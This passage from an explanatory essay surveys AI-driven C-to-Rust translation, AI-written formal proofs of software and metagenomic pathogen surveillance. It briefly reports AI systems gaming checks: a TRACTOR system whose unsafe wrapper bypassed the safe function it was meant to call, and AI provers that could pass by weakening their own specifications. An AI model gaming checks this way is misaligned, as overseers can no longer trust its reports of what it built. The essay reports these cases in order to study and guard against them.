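Henriksson first gave agents a lot of freedom, but later imposed some of the same structure as IDEAS. These projects used different programs and models, so we can't tell from them whether a tightly controlled harness or a freer agent translates better. Wang and colleagues offer a closer comparison on two small command-line tools, `tail` and `split`. Reboot produced versions of about 2,500 and 2,200 lines with no raw pointers, the unchecked memory addresses that C uses. C2SaferRust, an older system that improves a mechanical translation chunk by chunk, produced versions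 that each had over 11,000 lines and more than 200 raw pointers. Its developers used an earlier model and aimed only to reduce unsafe code, so the way the systems divide the work doesn't explain all of the difference.

### Translations that pass the checks and are still wrong

Developers of translation systems usually report how many translations pass their own checks. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) took the published translations from 11 systems, ran the C and Rust versions on the same inputs, and compared the results. All 11 systems had released faulty translations, with 160 defects in total, including 93 that caused wrong answers or crashes on ordinary inputs.

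The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. For 81 of these, the check had never compared the original and the translation on an input that reveals the fault. In one case, a system called VERT translated a function that returns 15 for the input 3 into one that returns 9. According to VERT's records, this translation had passed a mathematical checking tool, but the tool never reached the line that compares the two versions. A different fault makes C2SaferRust's version of `tail` print the last three lines of a file when a user asks for the last three bytes.

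Giving the model more freedom does not solve this problem. Ernst (2026) describes ACTOR, which lets an agent work freely within guardrails and which its developers say outperforms all previous tools. Hassnain re-tested 149 of its translations and found defects in 36, including 26 that ACTOR had counted as correct. About half the defects involved reading numbers. For example, C's usual functions accept a space before a number, but Rust's usual function does not. The true number of faults across the 11 systems is probably higher, because Hassnain's tests caught only 20% to 91% of planted bugs, depending on the system.

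Safety measurements can be misleading too. Okhravi and colleagues describe a TRACTOR team whose system wrote a safe version of a function and an unsafe wrapper that was supposed to call it. The wrapper did all the work itself and never called the safe version.

### New errors and new maintainers

These findings support the main objection to mass translation, that it may add logic errors to a library that has worked for decades. A memory-safe login check, for example, can still accept the wrong password. Bradley and Sastry reply that AI systems are better at checking code than at writing it, and that developers can test a translation in small steps and have experts review it. Hassnain's results show that many current systems fall short of this, but they also suggest a fairly easy remedy. The original program supplies the right answer for almost any input, so a harness can keep generating inputs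 and comparing the two versions' outputs. Someone repairing a flaw has no equally complete guide to what the patched program should do.

However, the original program is a poor guide to correct behaviour in the cases where C is unsafe. A Rust version of `greet` could shorten a long name, reject it or make room for it, and nothing in the C code indicates which is right. In principle, a TRACTOR translation should reproduce whatever the compiled C program reliably does, even if that behaviour comes from an error, but TRACTOR's automatic scoring skips such cases. Okhravi and colleagues consider it unclear how best to handle them. A harness can list these cases, but the people responsible for the library may have to decide what the translation should do in each one.

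Model costs are unlikely to stop a project like the Great Refactor. Reboot's translations cost about 8 cents per line, or about $8 million for 100 million lines, and a hundred copies in parallel would finish in under six months. Writing new tests at the researchers' pace would take roughly 50 to 100 person-years, which also fits within the proposed budget. But those rates come from programs of at most 23,000 lines, and the largest had the worst results. The rates also leave out the cost of fixing the errors that the tests find.

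A translated library also needs maintainers who know Rust, and many C libraries have only one or two maintainers. Bradley and Sastry would involve maintainers early and give them AI tools and documentation. Henriksson found that updating two translations to match new versions of the originals took less than an hour each, but those updates were easy because each Rust function corresponded to one original function. Safe Rust often requires a redesign that breaks this correspondence, as in the session example. Maintainers who want to keep following the C version may therefore have to accept either more unsafe code or harder updates.

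## Proving that software is correct

Comparing a translation with the original program can reveal errors only on the inputs tested. Even a ten-byte input has about 10^24 possible values, and a computer testing a million per second would need roughly 38 billion years to try them all. Formal verification covers every input by proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must never do.

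### A buffer and its contract

Suppose a program stores typed characters in a buffer with room for eight:

```c
#define CAPACITY 8
char items[CAPACITY];
int length = 0;

void add(char c) {
    items[length] = c;
    length = length + 1;
}

void key_pressed(char c) {
    if (length < CAPACITY) add(c);
}
```

The specification is that the program never writes outside `items`. The function `add` breaks this rule when the buffer already holds eight characters, because it writes a ninth past the end.

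A contract states what must be true before a function runs and what will be true afterwards. The contract for `add` requires that `length` is at least 0 and less than 8. If that holds, it guarantees that `length` goes up by one, the new character is in the last occupied place and the earlier characters are unchanged.

The proof also needs an invariant, a condition that holds before and after every operation. Here the invariant is that `length` stays between 0 and the capacity. If `length` is less than 8 before `add` runs, the write falls inside the array and the new length is at most 8, so the invariant still holds.

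Whoever proves `key_pressed` correct can ignore the code inside `add`. The invariant guarantees that `length` is at least 0, and the `if` test ensures that it is less than 8, so the contract's requirement is met. If an engineer later writes a faster `add` that keeps the same contract, only the proof of `add` has to change.

Larger proofs also use lemmas, which are intermediate results that someone proves once and then reuses. For example, the proof for a function that adds a whole word needs the lemma that if there is room for *n* more characters, there is still room for one more after adding fewer than *n*. The proof for any other function that adds several characters can use the same lemma.

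Each proof is therefore a bounded subtask. The AI system receives one function, its contract, the invariants and the contracts of any functions it calls, and it returns a proof. A proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are widely used systems that include such checkers.

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because a proof checker rejects a nonsensical proof and the model can try again. In the earlier example of a 40-hour project, a checker that accepted 5% of bad pieces left a 31% risk of a hidden error. A sound proof checker reduces that risk almost to zero, but only for errors that the specification rules out.

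### When an interrupt changes the length

The proofs above assume that nothing else changes `length` while these functions run. Suppose an engineer connects a second device that uses interrupts. When data arrives, the processor pauses the program, runs a short function that adds a character to the same buffer, and then resumes the program.

If the buffer holds seven characters when `key_pressed` checks it, there is room for one more. An interrupt then arrives and fills the last place. When `key_pressed` resumes, it calls `add`, which writes past the end of the array. Neither function's code has changed, but their proofs no longer describe what the program does.

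One fix is to switch interrupts off before checking the length and back on after adding the character. The contract for `add` must then also require that interrupts are off, so every function that calls `add` must either switch them off or require its own callers to have done so. Functions that only read `length` need new contracts too, because the value may be out of date a moment later. The change can spread through most of the program even if the new code is only a few lines.

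Somebody has to choose the new rule with the whole program in mind, since leaving interrupts off for too long could lose data. But once the rule is in place, the proof checker lists every proof that no longer works, and a harness can assign each one to a separate run. In the Rust example of the shared session record, by contrast, the bad design compiled and nothing identified the functions that needed to change.

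The people who verified seL4, a small operating-system core, avoided much of this trouble by designing it to run with interrupts off except at a few chosen points. They still had the problem in another form. They reported that adding one feature, which changed less than 5% of the code, broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about one person-year.

### What proofs cost before AI

seL4 controls which programs may use a computer's memory and processor, so a flaw in it could undermine everything that runs on top. It consisted of 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for each line of code, although the total includes building tools that later projects could reuse.

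The team proved seL4 correct in two stages, first showing that a detailed design matched the specification and then that the C code matched the design. The first stage was larger, and the team reported that about 80% of the effort in it went into establishing invariants and only 20% into showing that the design matched the specification.

Other verified programs have taken a lot of work too. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) cites CompCert, a C compiler whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Dafny is a programming language with an automatic prover. The prover saves much of the labour, but users often still have to supply invariants, and few programmers know enough logic to do that.

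Proofs also grow faster than the statements they prove. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) analysed 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and two other large projects, with about 215,000 lines of proof. They found that proof length grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement being proved, counting the definitions it depends on.

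If a statement of size *s* takes *cs*² lines to prove, ten separate statements of size *s*/10 take only *cs*²/10 lines in total, so dividing the property into ten would save 90% of the work. But if the pieces overlap so much that each still depends on half of the original definitions, the ten proofs would need 10 × *c*(*s*/2)² = 2.5*cs*² lines, more than the undivided proof. In a real project, the proofs could share lemmas, which would reduce the total. The formula describes proofs that people wrote, and AI systems may follow a different pattern, but it shows why it is important for contracts to keep each statement small, for example by mentioning only `length` rather than the state of the whole operating system.

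### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, all from Google's OSS-Fuzz service. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company, on the project.

Writing a specification for each library would normally be the hardest part of such a project. Anthropic and Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, which are like the test drivers in DARPA's competition and should not crash on any input. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the project converted these tests into formal specifications automatically. Fuzzing tries only some inputs, while each specification covers every input below a size limit.

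Claude proved such specifications for 239 fuzz tests, about two per library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof shows that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check programmers add to catch situations that should be impossible).

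The proofs are about compiled programs, the instructions a processor runs, rather than the C source code. A compiler bug therefore cannot undermine the result, and nobody has to rewrite the library in a language designed for verification. The drawback is that the proofs are long, with a typical program of 18,000 instructions needing about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. The whole project produced 180 million lines, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*.

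At the rate of the seL4 project, people would have needed 18,000 person-years to write 180 million lines of proof. This comparison overstates the achievement, because AI systems may write longer proofs than necessary, and the absence of crashes is a much weaker property than the one the seL4 team proved. But even if the true figure were a hundred times smaller, no group of human experts could have done the work for libraries like these.

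Attempts at proofs also exposed bugs. If a program can crash, there is no valid proof that it can't, and the step where the attempt fails often shows why it can crash. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In such cases, the proof covers the repaired version, which users still have to install.

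The project suggests that dividing the work need not be a long-horizon task for an AI system. Developers had in effect divided it years earlier when they chose which parts of their libraries to fuzz. Anthropic and Theorem then needed only one method to convert all 239 tests, and a failure on one program did not affect the others. Proving a single program correct was still a large task, because Claude had to find the invariants and lemmas that made a proof of several hundred thousand lines possible.

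Theorem had used the same idea before in a project called lf-lean, in which AI systems translated all 1,276 statements in a logic textbook from Rocq to Lean and proved that the two versions matched. *lf-lean* describes a "task-level specification generator", a rule that people write once and that produces the specification for every item. The AI systems handled 97% of the statements without help. Theorem says the project took about two days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 years to do it all by hand. The amount of human work therefore hardly depends on the number of statements, as long as one rule fits them all.

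### From project manager to reviewer

When Claude Code was new, Mike Dodds of Galois tried it on proofs that even experts find slow and difficult. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, he reports that it completed many complex steps by itself but needed him as a "project manager". Each step was a bounded subtask that the agent could do, and Dodds coordinated the work.

Later projects needed less human input. Paraskevopoulou used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to prove part of a compiler correct. The proof was about 6,000 lines long and took 94.5 hours, and no person wrote any of it. Experts had spent several months on a closely related proof of 4,200 lines. But Paraskevopoulou guided the work and gave Claude the earlier proof as a template, so Claude did not have to invent the overall approach.

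Models did far worse in a test without such support. The test gave Claude and OpenAI models, including Opus 4.6, the same prompts for 20 tasks from Verina, a benchmark of small programs with formal specifications. By April 2026, the models were passing the ordinary tests on most tasks but could prove at most about a quarter of the programs correct. These programs are much smaller than a compiler, so task size can't explain the difference. A template, a knowledgeable guide and many rounds of feedback from the proof checker probably explain it.

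Vaughan (2026) describes a project that relied heavily on such feedback. Coding agents wrote security software in SPARK, a language designed for verification. After every edit, an automatic prover checked the code against its contracts. The harness then compared the software's results with published answers, tested whether it could communicate with established programs such as OpenSSH, and checked whether its response times leaked secrets. If any check failed, the harness sent the agent a description of the kind of fault to look for. The human supervisor wrote neither code nor proofs, but set the direction and compared the specifications with published standards. zkSecurity, a security company, describes a similar setup, in which Claude Code works in a loop to write low-level code and prove it correct in Lean.

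Agents can now also work on very large proofs for days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. In 2024, mathematicians had started a project to formalize the proof, which they expected to take years.

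This is strong evidence that AI can make the parts of a large proof fit together, but not that a single run must last 11 days. Claude finished an intermediate theorem every 32 seconds on average, so many runs were probably working at the same time, and Lean can check each theorem separately. Claude also had two advantages that are rare in software. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof already showed one way to prove the theorem, and the theorem could not change during the work.

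The hardest coordination problem in proving software correct is changing an invariant. An AI system might prove 300 functions correct, then find that the invariant is too weak to prove the next one. Strengthening it may break dozens of finished proofs, and repairing those may reveal that the new invariant is also wrong. An agent that has followed the whole proof may choose a better invariant than a fresh run would. But a harness can record each invariant that failed and why, ask several runs for alternatives, and use the proof checker to count how many old proofs each alternative would break. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on the same program, so the need for a long-running agent remains unproven.

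A long-running prover is much less dangerous than an agent in charge of a hospital's network. It needs a copy of the program, a proof checker and computing time, but no passwords, internet connection or contact with maintainers. If it makes a mistake in a proof, the checker rejects the proof. People could therefore let it work for weeks without giving it power over anything outside its container.

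### What a proof checker cannot judge

A proof checker cannot determine whether a specification matches what people need. In the buffer example, suppose the specification requires only that `length` stays between 0 and 8. An `add` function that does nothing satisfies it, but the program then ignores every key the user presses. A contract can also apply only under an impossible condition, such as a length that is both less than 0 and greater than 8. Any function meets such a contract, because that condition never occurs.

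An AI system that writes both the specification and the proof could produce such an empty result, by mistake or because it is the easiest way to pass. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code system separates the two jobs. One agent writes the specification under human guidance, and a team of other agents then searches for proofs by itself (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). The system accepts a proof only if Lean confirms that it proves the approved specification, so the proving agents cannot make their job easier by changing what they have to prove.

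Specifications from fuzz tests have a different weakness, because some fuzz tests are faulty. FuzzingBrain (2026) examined 586 tests used by 70 OSS-Fuzz projects and submitted 53 fixes. By the time of its report, 45 had been confirmed or accepted, and repairing broken tests had exposed two real bugs in the software. If a faulty test never reaches the code it is meant to exercise, a proof that the test cannot crash will be valid but nearly worthless.

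A proof about a running program also depends on a description of the computer, which may leave out a lot. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the proofs from Anthropic and Theorem are for RISC-V processors and a simple version of the standard C library. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a more complicated version called glibc. Even comparing two pieces of text takes 316 instructions in the glibc routine that Leip's team had to analyse, compared with 14 in the simpler library.

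The security companies Zellic and V12 began work on x86 in mid-September 2026 and six weeks later published a proof that covers one small program from start to finish. They believe it is the first such proof for this combination of processor and library. The proof assumes one specific model of processor, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside the program. It also allows the program to crash during startup. Leip's team used leading AI models with expert guidance, and expects later proofs to reuse most of this work.

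The proof for the CompCert compiler relied on a wrong description of the processor. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert on randomly generated C programs and found that it sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for the processor's format. The proof had not ruled this out because the description left out the size limit. The researchers also found hundreds of bugs in other compilers, but after six years of processor time they had found no wrong translations in the part of CompCert that the proof covered.

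A more recent case is SP1 Hypercube, which produces short certificates that a program ran correctly, so others need not run it again. After its developers announced that they had verified it in Lean, a bug came to light. The Ethereum Foundation lists what people still had to trust, which they could not have learned from the word "verified" alone. The proofs covered some of the rules that represent RISC-V instructions. They relied on the official description of those instructions, on the tools that converted the rules into Lean, and on the assumption that later processing did not change what the rules meant.

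Even the checking software can have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) reports that Lean displayed a very short and meaningless proof of the theorem as correct. The bug was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, and the developers have fixed it. It did not affect Lean's kernel, the small core that applies the rules of logic, but it would have fooled anyone who relied on the on-screen marks that show whether a proof is correct. A harness can guard against this by sending each finished proof to a separate checking program. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that such programs are becoming standard for new Lean proofs.

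Keles concludes from such cases that people should stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead say which properties they have proved and what they have assumed without proof. When verification took years, other researchers studied the few finished projects closely and built on them, and even those turned out to have bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of verified software by a thousand, which is far too much for experts to examine as closely.

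This revives an objection from the 1970s, when the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that people trust mathematical proofs because other mathematicians read, discuss and reuse them, and that nobody would do this for long, dull proofs about programs. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes the new interest in verification mainly to AI, which makes proofs easier to produce and also writes code that no person fully understands. Automatic checking largely answers the objection for proofs, because nobody needs to read them. The objection still applies to the specification, which people do need to read.

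Tests can replace some of that reading. A harness can plant a bug in a program and check whether the specification rules it out. It can also compare a specification with existing software. Anthropic and Theorem had Claude write an interpreter for part of the Python language and prove that it followed a formal description of how Python behaves. The interpreter and standard Python then ran more than 1.7 million random programs, and their results matched in 99.95% of cases. OpenNET describes the remaining 850 or so as known special cases. These tests are all bounded subtasks, but they cannot reveal a requirement that nobody has thought of.

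### No crashes or correct behaviour

Proving the absence of crashes avoids much of this difficulty, because nearly every program should meet the same specification. For example, a library should not write outside its memory, whatever its users need it to do. This shared specification let Anthropic and Theorem treat 123 very different libraries in the same way. Such proofs also address the memory errors that the Great Refactor is meant to remove.

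Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues on these grounds that AI could end the race to patch one vulnerability after another by proving that the flaws are absent. For memory errors in small libraries, this now looks realistic. Unlike translation into Rust, a proof about the compiled program leaves the code unchanged, so it cannot introduce new logic errors, and maintainers can keep using a language they already know. But the proof applies only to that compiled program, so the harness must repeat or adapt it for each new release of the library, and even for a new version of the compiler. Rust's compiler checks every new version of the library automatically.

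A proof can rule out errors that cause no crash only if the specification describes what the program should do. Such descriptions are easiest to find where a published standard exists. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's official specification. Cryptography is another good case. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that AI models wrote entirely in low-level code for six processor families. Each routine has a proof that it computes exactly what its specification says and takes the same time whatever the secret key is. The second property rules out a way of stealing keys that ordinary tests often miss.

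AlphaProof Code's proofs for Signal, a private messaging app, are more ambitious. They show that the compiled code provides several security guarantees. For example, someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages, and a conversation becomes secure again after an attacker loses access. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that nobody had connected guarantees like these to the unmodified code of a widely used program. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes the result as covering Signal's core cryptographic protections down to individual machine instructions.

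The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. At a hundred lines an hour, an expert would need about 260 hours to read those 26,000 lines. That is a modest amount of work for a program that protects so many people's messages, and the processor description can be reused for other programs. But it is far more time than the 123 libraries needed for each fuzz test, and the reader must understand both cryptography and Lean.

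The proofs also leave out much of Signal. They concern a small program built from Signal's library for two-person conversations, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps and key generation among the parts that the proofs do not cover. An attacker who finds a flaw in the phone app can read messages on the screen, however good the encryption is.

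Most software has no published standard, and its developers have never written down exactly what it should do. Keles thinks this problem gets worse the closer a program is to its users, because no formula defines a correct screen layout. Even so, people can often prove one important property without describing everything else. Category, which develops blockchain software, proved that any transaction its system accepts will be able to pay its fee. The proof took people four weeks in July 2025, and Category now expects that AI agents could do more than 95% of it. People would still have to decide that this property was worth proving and state it exactly.

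In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and assumptions. They discuss a case in which the head of Claude Code at Anthropic asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formally describe one of the company's programs. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding them does not prove the rest of the code correct. The fixes are still immediately useful to a defender, and the formal description can guide later fuzzing.

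Given these differences in cost, it makes sense for defenders to prove the absence of crashes for as many small libraries as possible, and to reserve specification experts for encryption, login checks and the few other places where wrong behaviour does the most damage. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* similarly recommends widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines as the safer investments, and calls for definite plans to deploy the verified code. For larger programs and organisations with little money, it advises combining verification with other defences that can be ready sooner.

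## Watching for new pathogens

AI does bounded tasks best when a program can test the result in seconds, as is often possible in software. Watching for new diseases is a large defensive project with few such tests. Doctors usually notice a new disease when they see patients with unusual symptoms. That would be too late for a virus that, like HIV, spreads for years before it makes people seriously ill.

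Most wastewater monitoring uses PCR tests, which look for a chosen stretch of genetic material. *Metagenomics*, from the US biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, compares this to searching a document for a particular word. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a virus that nobody has a test for. SecureBio runs such monitoring through a group that was called the Nucleic Acid Observatory until 2026.

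### From sewage to an alarm

SecureBio belongs to CASPER, a US network that has published the largest set of untargeted wastewater data. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites that serve 13 million people. Each sample produced about a billion read pairs. A read is a short stretch of genetic code, and the sequencing machine reads each fragment from both ends. The calculations below count a pair as one read.

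People and machines do the first steps. An automatic sampler collects small amounts of sewage throughout the day, and technicians then extract and sequence its genetic material. SecureBio staff also collect nasal swabs in Boston, and had more than 16,000 by March 2026.

Ordinary software then compares the reads with known genomes. Most reads come from bacteria, including many that live in the sewers, and only about one in 10,000 comes from a human virus. Known viruses such as measles are fairly easy to recognise. New ones are harder, and the software looks for them in several ways.

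One method uses software to look for signs of genetic engineering. If someone alters a known virus, its genome will contain a junction where the familiar sequence meets something else. Unrelated fragments also join by accident during sequencing, so the software raises an alarm only if the same junction appears at least twice. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses* reports a test on 35 billion read pairs that raised 14 alarms. Thirteen were false, and the other came from a harmless laboratory tool derived from HIV. If one appearance had been enough, the test would have raised about 12,000 alarms. The observatory kept the code private because an attacker could use it to design a virus that escapes detection.

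Another method looks for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common, whether or not it resembles a known organism. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) describes a test on 84 billion read pairs from one city. The software found organisms that were becoming more common, but so many short sequences were increasing that it had difficulty assembling them into longer ones. The team turned to methods it could deploy sooner. The obstacle was dismissing harmless increases automatically, and an AI system with a longer horizon would not obviously have solved that problem.

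METAGENE-1, a narrow model released in January 2025, has 7 billion parameters and learned to predict genetic sequences from more than 1.5 trillion bases of wastewater DNA and RNA. Its developers found that it was good at identifying reads from human pathogens. But a classifier that wrongly flagged one read in 10,000 would produce 100,000 false alarms per billion-read sample, so a good score on a labelled test set is weak evidence that a model could run a warning system.

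Experts used to review every alarm the software raised. By July 2025 the engineering detector had processed 892 billion read pairs and flagged 413 groups of reads. Only 43 were correct detections, all harmless and mostly due to laboratory contamination. The observatory aims to do three sequencing runs of 25 billion pairs each week, which would produce about 35 flags at that rate.

SecureBio (2026) now gives flagged reads to leading AI models, along with the software's notes, a search tool for genetic databases and written criteria. The models settle the clear-cut cases, which has reduced human review by about 80%. Here, a general model handles a bounded subtask within a narrow system. SecureBio does not report how often the models dismiss a flag that an expert would have kept, and a wrong dismissal could do far more harm than a false alarm.

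Planting known examples is one way to measure such errors. *Testing Genetic Engineering Detection with Spike-Ins* describes a test of the detector in which researchers added viral particles to three wastewater samples and left a fourth untouched. A similar test of the models could add engineered sequences to their queue. It would show whether the models recognise them, but not how much of a new virus would reach the sewage.

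### How many people are infected before an alarm

The expected number of reads from a virus in one week is

reads = *N* × *b* × *i*

where *N* is the total number of reads that week, *i* is the percentage of people newly infected, and *b* is the share of reads that come from the virus for each percentage point of *i*.

*Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) estimated *b* by combining sequencing data from earlier studies with estimates of how many people were infected at the time. Its highest value for SARS-CoV-2 was 2.4 × 10^(−7). At that value, a billion reads would include 240 from the virus in a week when 1% of people become infected, or 24 when 0.1% do.

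Weekly reads of the pathogen add up over an outbreak, just as weekly infections do. If an alarm requires *K* of these reads in total, it goes off when the percentage of people infected so far reaches *K*/(*N* × *b*). With *K* = 100, *N* = one billion reads a week and the value of *b* above, this is about 0.4%.

The result depends heavily on the virus and on how researchers collected and processed the sewage. The table shows how many people in a city of one million would be infected by the time sequencing a billion reads a week had produced 100 reads from the virus. It uses the sequencing depths that Grimm and colleagues calculated from three US studies, led by Rothman, Crits-Christoph and Spurbeck.

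| Study behind the estimate | Norovirus | SARS-CoV-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rothman | 9 | 17,000 |
| Crits-Christoph | 80 | 4,300 |
| Spurbeck | 12,000 | would not reach 100 reads |

Norovirus, a stomach virus that spreads through faeces, is much easier to find in sewage than a respiratory virus. Influenza A did not appear in the untargeted data. Grimm and colleagues think the large differences between studies come partly from the sewers, where stormwater and bacteria dilute the signal, and partly from laboratory methods. Nobody can know in advance which row or column a new virus would resemble.

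The costs vary just as widely. Detecting a virus like SARS-CoV-2 at one site before 1% of people were infected would cost between $144,000 and $11.8 million a year. Detecting it before 0.01% were infected would cost between $2 million and more than $1 billion. Laboratories can reduce the lower figures to well under $300,000 with probes that pull out the genetic material of chosen viruses, but the probes may miss an unexpected virus.

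Finding an engineered virus takes more sequencing because few of its reads cross a junction. In the observatory's simulations, the software flagged only 1.2% of reads from altered genomes. The team estimated that a system sequencing 25 billion read pairs a week, costing about $1.5 million a year, would typically raise an alarm after 0.2% of people had been infected. That estimate assumed a *b* about twice the value Grimm and colleagues later derived from the same study. With their value, the figure would be closer to 0.4%.

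### Deeper sequencing or faster results

Doubling the number of reads halves the share of people infected when the alarm goes off. If infections double every three days, the alarm comes three days earlier. With ten times as many reads, it comes about ten days earlier. Each further gain of three days requires adding as much sequencing as the programme already does.

Faster processing can be a better investment, because an outbreak keeps growing while the sample is in transit or in the laboratory. In the Crits-Christoph example, at the same growth rate, 4,300 people would be infected when the sampler collected the sewage that revealed the outbreak, and about 22,000 when the result arrived a week later. If the result took three days, about 8,600 people would be infected when it arrived.

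CASPER's fastest result so far took seven days, for a measles sample from 9 March 2026. SecureBio sees a way to reach five days and, with much more money, eventually three. Going from seven days to three would save more time than doubling the amount of sequencing would. AI can shorten the analysis, but samples still have to be transported and prepared, and the sequencing machine alone runs for more than a day.

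The choice of sampling site can matter even more. Air travellers spread new viruses quickly, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a traveller-based surveillance programme at airports. With the CDC and the company Ginkgo Biosecurity, SecureBio compared pooled aircraft wastewater from Boston's airport with the city's sewage. In *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, McLaren (2026) reports that human viruses were typically about 13 times as common in the aircraft samples as in the sewage, probably because the aircraft samples contained fewer sewer bacteria to dilute them.

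If one person in 1,000 has COVID-19, detecting it would take about $75 of sequencing with aircraft wastewater, compared with $1,000 with city sewage. If infections double every three days, a signal thirteen times stronger would allow detection about 11 days earlier. But the comparison covers only four days of samples from one airport. Far fewer people also contribute to an aircraft sample, so the sample is more likely to miss a rare infection altogether.

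### One child among a million people

CASPER's most striking result so far came from Cook County, Illinois. In *Detection of a Single Measles Infection Using Untargeted Ultra-Deep Metagenomic Sequencing*, Poretsky, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) found 43 measles reads among more than 900 million from a plant that serves over a million people. They matched the virus to a child who had caught measles abroad.

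Confirming the match took several kinds of evidence. The researchers ran PCR tests on samples from four dates, and only the sample with the measles reads was positive. They sequenced that sample again with probes for measles and compared the results with the virus from the child, whose home and hospital were in the plant's catchment area. Health officials had also asked doctors to watch for other cases, and found none.

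The detection is impressive but probably not typical. At Grimm and colleagues' highest SARS-CoV-2 value, one new infection among a million people would produce an average of 0.02 reads in a sample of this size, about 2,000 times fewer than the researchers found. Measles may be easier to detect, and the laboratory methods differed, but chance probably played a part too. *Early detection of local SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks by wastewater surveillance* (Nauta, McManus and colleagues, 2023) found in simulations that the amount of virus in sewage varies even when the number of infected people stays the same. CASPER has now detected measles 21 times, but SecureBio has not established how many cases CASPER missed.

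The result also came too late to change anything. The sequencing data arrived 19 days after the sample, and by then the local health department was already responding to the child's illness. *Wastewater sequencing uncovers early, cryptic SARS-CoV-2 variant transmission* reported finding new variants in wastewater up to 14 days before tests on patients did, a lead that a 19-day delay would erase.

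### Looking in hospitals

Britain's main metagenomic programme, mSCAPE, collects data from hospital patients to look for national trends and unusual pathogens. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) leads it. According to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* implementation report (2026), eight large hospital sites were sending data by July 2026. In a pilot last winter, mSCAPE found microbes suspected of causing disease in over 90% of about 900 samples.

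That result is useful for hospitals, but it doesn't measure how well mSCAPE would detect a new pathogen, since common infections could account for nearly all of it. The government gives no false alarm rate. UKHSA plans to test the system with artificial constructs, which could show whether it detects something unfamiliar.

Hospital sequencing is fast. In a related project at 18 hospital sites, doctors got a diagnosis in seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. A positive result also identifies a sick person, whom doctors can treat and isolate. But hospitals see only people ill enough to come in, so they would miss the early spread of a virus that causes no symptoms for months. Wastewater testing covers people who never see a doctor, but CIDRAP's *Look to the sewers* (2026) notes that it misses homes with septic tanks and can pick up someone who was only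 passing through.

### No quick test for an outbreak

PCR can confirm that a sequence was in a sample, but not that the virus is spreading or makes people ill. The most convincing evidence of either is often more cases, which the system is supposed to prevent.

Even a correct detection can have an innocent explanation. In *Evaluating Outward Assembly on a Surprising Junction*, Fields (2025) describes an alarm about SARS-CoV-2 joined to a synthetic sequence, which could have indicated an engineered virus. Software called outward assembly helped by searching for overlapping reads and piecing together more of the genome around the junction. This takes less than an hour even with tens of billions of read pairs (Nucleic Acid Observatory, *Outward Assembly*). The decisive facts were that the laboratory worked with SARS-CoV-2 and that the synthetic part matched something it had been using, so the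 alarm was almost certainly due to contamination.

Explaining a mumps detection near an international airport required knowledge of foreign vaccines. The virus did not match the strains circulating in the US or the vaccine used there, but it exactly matched a vaccine used in other countries. SecureBio concluded that someone had probably been vaccinated shortly before flying in.

### The case for an agent that investigates

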